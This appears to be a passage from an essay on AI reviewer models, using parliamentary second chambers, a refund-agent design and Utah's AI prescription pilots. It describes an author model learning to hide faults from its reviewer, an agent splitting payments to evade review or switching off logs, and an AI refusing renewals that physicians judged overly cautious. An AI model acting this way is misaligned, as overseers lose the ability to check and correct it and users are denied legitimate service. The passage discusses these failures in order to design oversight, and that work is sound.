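Every model's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code. If the strict reviewers had held everything they rejected, they would have stopped a lot of good work and still let many errors through.

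Repeating the review may not help either. In earlier work that Song describes, a second round by the same model raised false alarms by 62% without finding more real errors. Song has since found problems in some of those records and no longer relies on their conclusions, so this is weak evidence.

A second look can succeed without new information. GPT-6 Astra corrected most of its wrong judgments about simulators just by reviewing them, yet it was also one of the strict reviewers that rejected so much correct code. The simulator task probably gave the model what it needed to find its mistakes, while the coding task did not. More thinking can find a clue that is already in the material, but if only a customer knows the missing fact, or it is stored in another company's database, someone has to obtain it.

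Delay also works in politics as a threat, because ministers want their laws in force before the next election. An author model has no such deadline, so a hold puts no pressure on it unless its training penalises lost time. The wait inconveniences the user instead. A hold can still put pressure on the developer, who may fix a recurring fault to stop users complaining. Like the effects of a parliamentary delay, this takes weeks, and someone has to read the log.

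### Acts that cannot be undone

If the Commons overrides the Lords and turns out to be wrong, a later parliament can repeal the law. But an AI agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong address can't get it back. If a hold on such an act expires and the act goes ahead automatically, the delay has only postponed the damage.

The Lords can still veto a bill to postpone an election, which would take away voters' means of correcting a mistake, but not a bill that is merely very harmful. This suggests that an AI reviewer should be able to veto actions that remove a means of correction, which is a sharper test than how serious an action is. An AI agent that deletes the only backup or switches off the activity log removes such a means, even if it does no visible harm that day.

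Repeal, however, cannot give back the years that someone spent in prison under an unjust law. Britain still lets the Commons pass criminal laws over the Lords' objection, again because MPs have a mandate and must face the voters they may have harmed. An author model does not stand for election, which supports giving AI reviewers more power over irreversible acts than the Lords have over ordinary bills.

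Engineers can also make some acts reversible. AgentCity holds the money for a task in escrow until the system has verified the work. A company can delay outgoing emails or keep deleted files for a month. With these changes, a short hold is enough for acts that would otherwise need a veto. But no such change can reverse the disclosure of a secret once an outsider has read it.

Refusing to act can be irreversible too. The infant in Penda's 2025 study who died after low oxygen readings needed treatment at once, and a system that blocked every disputed order could have delayed it. "Block when in doubt" is a safe rule for a bank transfer that can wait until Monday, but not for oxygen. Ireland lets emergency laws through quickly and has them lapse after 90 days. Expiry works for a law, which applies every day, but not for a single dose or payment. For urgent acts that can't be undone, the operator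 has to arrange in advance for a person who can decide immediately.

A veto also works only if it covers every route to the blocked action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends deliberately causing the failures that a checkpoint is meant to stop, then checking that a rejection blocks every path and that a changed action needs fresh approval. Suppose a reviewer blocks a payment of $10,000. The agent might split it into ten payments of $1,000, each too small to trigger a review. Peers would notice this and complain, but software will usually catch only the routes that someone thought to test.

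### Secure seats and retrained models

An AI reviewer's developer can replace it for objecting too much, whereas a peer or a Canadian senator has a secure seat. The developer can also train the author model to win the reviewer's approval, a problem the chambers face only in a milder form.

Suppose an author model writes 100 answers, 20 of them faulty. The reviewer objects to 15 of the faulty answers and misses the other five, so it approves 85. The developer then rewards the author model for approved answers until the reviewer approves all 100. The author model may have learned to avoid the 15 faults that the reviewer could see, or to make all 20 faults in a form that the reviewer misses.

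| | Before training | After learning to avoid visible faults | After learning to hide faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty answers | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Faulty answers approved | 5 | 5 | 20 |

After training, the reviewer's log looks the same whether the model has improved or has only learned to get past the reviewer. To tell the difference, the developer needs a check that played no part in the training, such as a different reviewer or answers that people have marked. Ministers also learn to anticipate the Lords, but they can't submit a bill thousands of times to find out what gets through. Peers also change what they look for, and outsiders tell them when a minister has hidden something.

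Secure seats make it hard to remove bad reviewers, a problem that retraining avoids. Britain took until 2026 to remove the last hereditary peers from the House of Lords, while a developer can replace a bad reviewer in an afternoon. A secure reviewer may also still fail to think independently. Song describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later models could see the earlier ones' conclusions and simply confirmed them, without any pressure from a developer.

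AI reviewers therefore need a substitute for tenure that still lets someone correct them. The developer could keep each version in place for a set period. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests that private companies separate their appeals staff from the people they review and let an outside body hear further appeals. If similarly separate staff controlled changes to the AI reviewer, a product team would find it harder to weaken the reviewer before a deadline. A determined company could still weaken it, because the company employs those staff.

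### What experiments can settle

One large advantage of AI review over a parliament is that researchers can test it. BOBA's ten models produced 21,800 reviews, and each wrong piece of code had a correct version for comparison. Ali could apply two rules to the same review and see which gave the better result. Nobody can rerun the passage of the cannabis bill without a Senate to compare the results. Among the chambers, Canada's reform came closest to an experiment, but a new government arrived at about the same time as the new senators.

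Parliamentary evidence still has some strengths, because the chambers' records cover real disputes over many years and show how people learned to exploit the rules. Opponents of assisted dying used delay against a bill in 2014 and again, with far more amendments, from 2025. A test in which each model writes only one review can't show that kind of learning.

Results can also go out of date or fail to carry over to another model. The menu that stopped Qwen from changing any right answers to wrong ones led Mistral to replace all of its right answers. A developer who changes the author model or the reviewer should repeat the test before relying on its results.

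Some disputes have no agreed answer to check a reviewer against. Ali's tasks had a best policy because the software defined one, and Ali acknowledges that the goals of real institutions can be contested. An experiment can measure how many right answers a reviewer turns into wrong ones, but it can't determine how much weight a protected group should get, or whether dying patients should be able to ask for help to end their lives. Those questions need people with the authority to answer them, however accurate the reviewer becomes.

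## A worked design: when to amend, hold or block

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to answer its customers and issue refunds. The agent is the author model, and a second model reviews every message and payment before it takes effect. All the retailer's figures are invented. Refunds are a convenient example because a retailer has written rules for many of them, and the loss from most mistakes can be measured in money.

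### A different power for each kind of output

The reviewer's power depends on what it is reviewing.

| Kind of output | Example | Reviewer's power | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a written rule, and software can confirm it | A reply promises a refund 40 days after delivery, when the limit is 30 | Amend | The software check |
| Depends on judgment | An apology sounds curt | Advise | The author model |
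| Would be costly if wrong | A $900 refund for a parcel that the courier's records show as delivered | Hold until a deadline | A named refunds manager |
| Appears on a short list of irreversible acts | An email would give a customer's address to someone who hasn't proved their identity | Block | The list, which only the retailer's privacy officer can change |

The power to amend works like Ali's evidence gate, so the reviewer has to name the broken rule and offer a version that complies.

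The block list has two other entries: deleting the records of a disputed order, and switching off the review or its log. Large refunds aren't on the list because the retailer can survive a bad payment and may get the money back. The reviewer can't add to the list, because it could then turn any strong objection into a veto. The software adds up each customer's refunds over 30 days to stop the agent from splitting a large refund into small ones.

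### Rewriting an answer instead of refusing it

Suppose a customer wants to return a coat after 40 days, and the retailer's policy allows store credit until day 60. The agent promises a cash refund. The reviewer could change the promise to store credit and leave the rest of the reply alone. That would be more useful than deleting the reply, which would leave the customer without an answer.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained OpenAI models to handle dangerous requests in a similar way. Earlier models had learned to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to want. The new method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Further training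 then rewards each answer by

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing the task or by offering a good alternative. For example, a full but dangerous answer might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe partial answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

The researchers compared two models that differed only in safety training. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe completion.

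OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, and one result was slightly unfavourable to it. In automated grading, the safe-completion model gave a few more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The automated helpfulness scores are also less convincing than the human ones, because the scoring guide gave every bare refusal the lowest mark.

The study supports looking for a useful answer within the rules, but it doesn't show that a second model can reliably write one, because the models were learning to write their own answers, not to edit another model's.

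The retailer also shouldn't copy the reward formula, because it lets helpfulness make up for a small violation. A very helpful answer that slightly breaks a rule could score 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, more than the compliant answer's 0.6. The reviewer should check the rule first and compare only the versions that comply.

A later method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The retailer's agent can do the same when the reviewer blocks a message. It can't send the address, but it can explain how to prove identity.

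### Gains and losses over 10,000 outputs

If the agent gets 95% of 10,000 outputs right, 500 are wrong. A reviewer whose changes always take effect might correct 60% of the wrong outputs and spoil 2% of the right ones. It would then fix 300 and spoil 190, a net gain of 110 correct outputs. If it spoiled 4% of the right ones, it would spoil 380, and the retailer would end up with 80 fewer correct outputs than it had without the reviewer. The reviewer breaks even when it spoils about 3.2% of the right outputs.

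This assumes that every change to a wrong output makes it right. If a fifth of those changes only replace one mistake with another, there are 240 repairs, and the gain at the 2% rate falls from 110 to 50.

Dividing the powers prevents most of the bad changes. Suppose 200 of the 300 repairs fix violations of written rules, and the other 100 are matters of judgment. Software checks the alleged violations, but a few of its rules are out of date, so it lets through 10 of the 190 bad changes, or 20 of the 380. The author model receives the remaining changes as advice. The table leaves out holds and blocks.

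| What takes effect | Net gain if the reviewer would spoil 2% | Net gain if it would spoil 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Every change the reviewer wants | +110 | −80 |
| Confirmed rule violations only; the author model ignores all advice | +190 | +180 |
| The same, but the author model follows half of the good advice and a tenth of the bad | +222 | +194 |
| The same, but the author model follows half of all advice | +150 | +50 |

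The divided powers do better in every row and help most when the reviewer is bad. But if the author model follows good and bad advice equally often, the retailer would do better with the advice switched off. By the break-even rule, advice helps only if the author model is more than 1.8 times as likely to follow good advice as bad with the better reviewer, and more than 3.6 times as likely with the worse one.

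### When a hold pays

A hold is worth its cost when

chance of error × chance that the hold leads to a correction × loss avoided > cost of waiting.

Suppose a customer asks for a $900 refund on a laptop that never arrived, but the courier's records show a delivery. In past cases like this, 30% of refunds were wrong, and the refunds manager caught 70% of those. Holding the refund for the manager to review would therefore save 0.3 × 0.7 × $900, or $189, on average. Waiting a day costs $6 in staff time and $14 in lost goodwill, so the average net saving is $169.

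For a $40 kettle refund with the same chances, the hold is worth only $8.40. The retailer should pay it at once, even though the refund may well be wrong. A large refund doesn't justify a hold by itself. If only 2% of refunds like the laptop one were wrong, holding it would be worth $12.60, less than the cost of waiting.

The manager may also turn down a customer who deserves the money. If that happens to 5% of the rightful claims and costs $150 each time, it adds about $5 to the cost of each hold on a laptop or kettle refund, which is too little to change either result.

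The chance of a correction depends on the person who answers. If the manager approves everything without looking, the chance is zero and a hold is never worthwhile. The retailer can measure the chance by planting errors, and should do so again if the number of holds rises, because the manager will have less time for each.

The same calculation can set the length of the deadline. If a second day raised the chance of a correction from 70% to 75%, it would be worth another 0.3 × 0.05 × $900, or $13.50. Waiting that extra day would cost $14, so the retailer should set the deadline at one day.

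### Missed deadlines and repeated objections

If the manager doesn't answer within a day, the decision passes to a second named person, who has four hours to answer. If neither answers, a refund to the card the customer paid with goes ahead, but a refund to any other account waits until someone decides. The rules differ because a refund to the original card reaches the real customer even if an impostor requested it, while a new account could belong to the impostor.

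In the laptop cases, refusing every unanswered refund would deny seven customers their money for every three bad payments it stopped. It would also give the reviewer a veto whenever the staff were busy. But paying unanswered refunds sends the money out without anyone considering the objection, so if staff miss more than, say, 2% of deadlines, the retailer needs fewer holds or more people. Blocks have no deadline, so staff can't release a blocked act by ignoring it.

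The reviewer must put all its objections in one message, most serious first. The author model can then revise its answer or keep it. The reviewer gets a second turn only if the revision breaks a written rule or new evidence arrives, such as the courier's photograph of the doorstep. After that, the author model's answer goes out if the dispute is about judgment, but the manager settles any dispute about a costly refund. New objections never extend the deadline.

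### Utah's prescription pilots

The retailer doesn't have to give the reviewer all its powers on the first day. Utah is loosening controls in stages in a pilot that began in October 2026, although there an AI system makes the first decision and physicians review it. The company Nolla Health has an app that diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

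| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not have missed any "hard stops", such as pregnancy or severe acne, which should keep it from prescribing. If the company misses a target, it can't advance, and a severe adverse event sends every case back to physicians for approval. The office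 is also less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

The stages are too small to rule out rare harms. A system that seriously harmed 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of harming none of the first 100, and one that seriously harmed 0.6% would have about the same chance of harming none of the first 500. The agreement target may not be demanding. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla reported that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. The pilot is also too new to show whether the stages work.

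In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still approving every renewal after seven months. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. When it declined to renew, they agreed only 69% of the time and called the rest "overly cautious". These figures imply about 85% agreement overall, but that rate doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of decision. The sample was small, and the physicians worked with Doctronic.

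One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save patients trouble, but it might let through some renewals that the system had correctly stopped. The retailer faces the same risk if it loosens its reviewer after complaints about false alarms.

At first, Doctronic's whole pilot could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions, but Utah now requires 250 for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. The retailer should likewise count separately for each kind of rule, because 100 correct changes to return dates are little evidence about warranty claims.

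For each kind of rule, a person could approve the reviewer's first 100 amendments before they take effect, check amendments 101 to 500 afterwards, and then check a 10% sample of the rest. In the example above, the better reviewer makes 210 amendments in 10,000 outputs and gets 200 (95%) right, so it would just meet Utah's target. The worse reviewer gets 91% right and would stay in the first stage. Progress could be slow. If one kind of rule accounts for a tenth of the better reviewer's amendments, the reviewer would need nearly 48,000 outputs to make its first 100 amendments of that kind.

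### What to log and when to change the reviewer's powers

The log should include the original output, because nobody can count spoils without it. It should also include the reviewer's first objection and evidence, the final version, who decided, how long the customer waited, and any later evidence of who was right, such as the inspection of a returned parcel.

Doctronic's contract with Utah is a useful model for summarising such a log. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report each month how many requests were accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each type of decision. The company must also report complaints and harm to patients, and supply a random sample of successes and failures.

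The retailer can usually tell whether more than half of the reviewer's proposed changes are repairs by checking a sample of 100. For the better reviewer, 300 of 490 proposed changes are repairs (61%), compared with 300 of 680 (44%) for the worse one. Checking 100 right outputs at random would be much less informative, because the better reviewer would spoil about two of them and the worse one about four. But the proposed changes don't include mistakes that the reviewer missed, so the retailer also needs planted errors and a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer left alone.

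The retailer could then use limits like these:

| Power | Widen it when | Narrow it when |
|---|---|---|
| Amend | At least 95 of the last 100 amendments of one kind were right and none did serious harm | Fewer than 90 were right, or one did serious harm; a person then approves each amendment again |
| Advise | The author model passes the break-even rule in a trial on a new kind of output | The author model fails the rule; the retailer then switches off that kind of advice |
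| Hold | Holds of one kind save more than twice what they cost; the retailer then tries holding smaller refunds | They save less than they cost, or staff miss too many deadlines |
| Block | The privacy officer finds another act that the retailer cannot undo | Engineers make a listed act reversible |

The team that benefits from faster refunds should not set these limits alone. In Utah, a company can propose its own safety targets, but the state office and the regulator have to approve them. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows changes to Nolla's plan only in writing and with every party's signature, and runs for 12 months. The retailer could require its auditors to sign any change to the reviewer's powers, and let those powers lapse after a year unless someone renews them.

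Before the system starts, it should also consult the people who will answer the holds. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop and said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

A better author model can also be a reason to narrow the reviewer's powers, as in the opening section's example. If a new version of the agent got 98% of outputs right, the better reviewer, free to change anything, would reduce the number of correct outputs by 76 instead of increasing it by 110. The retailer should therefore return the reviewer to the first stage whenever it replaces either model.
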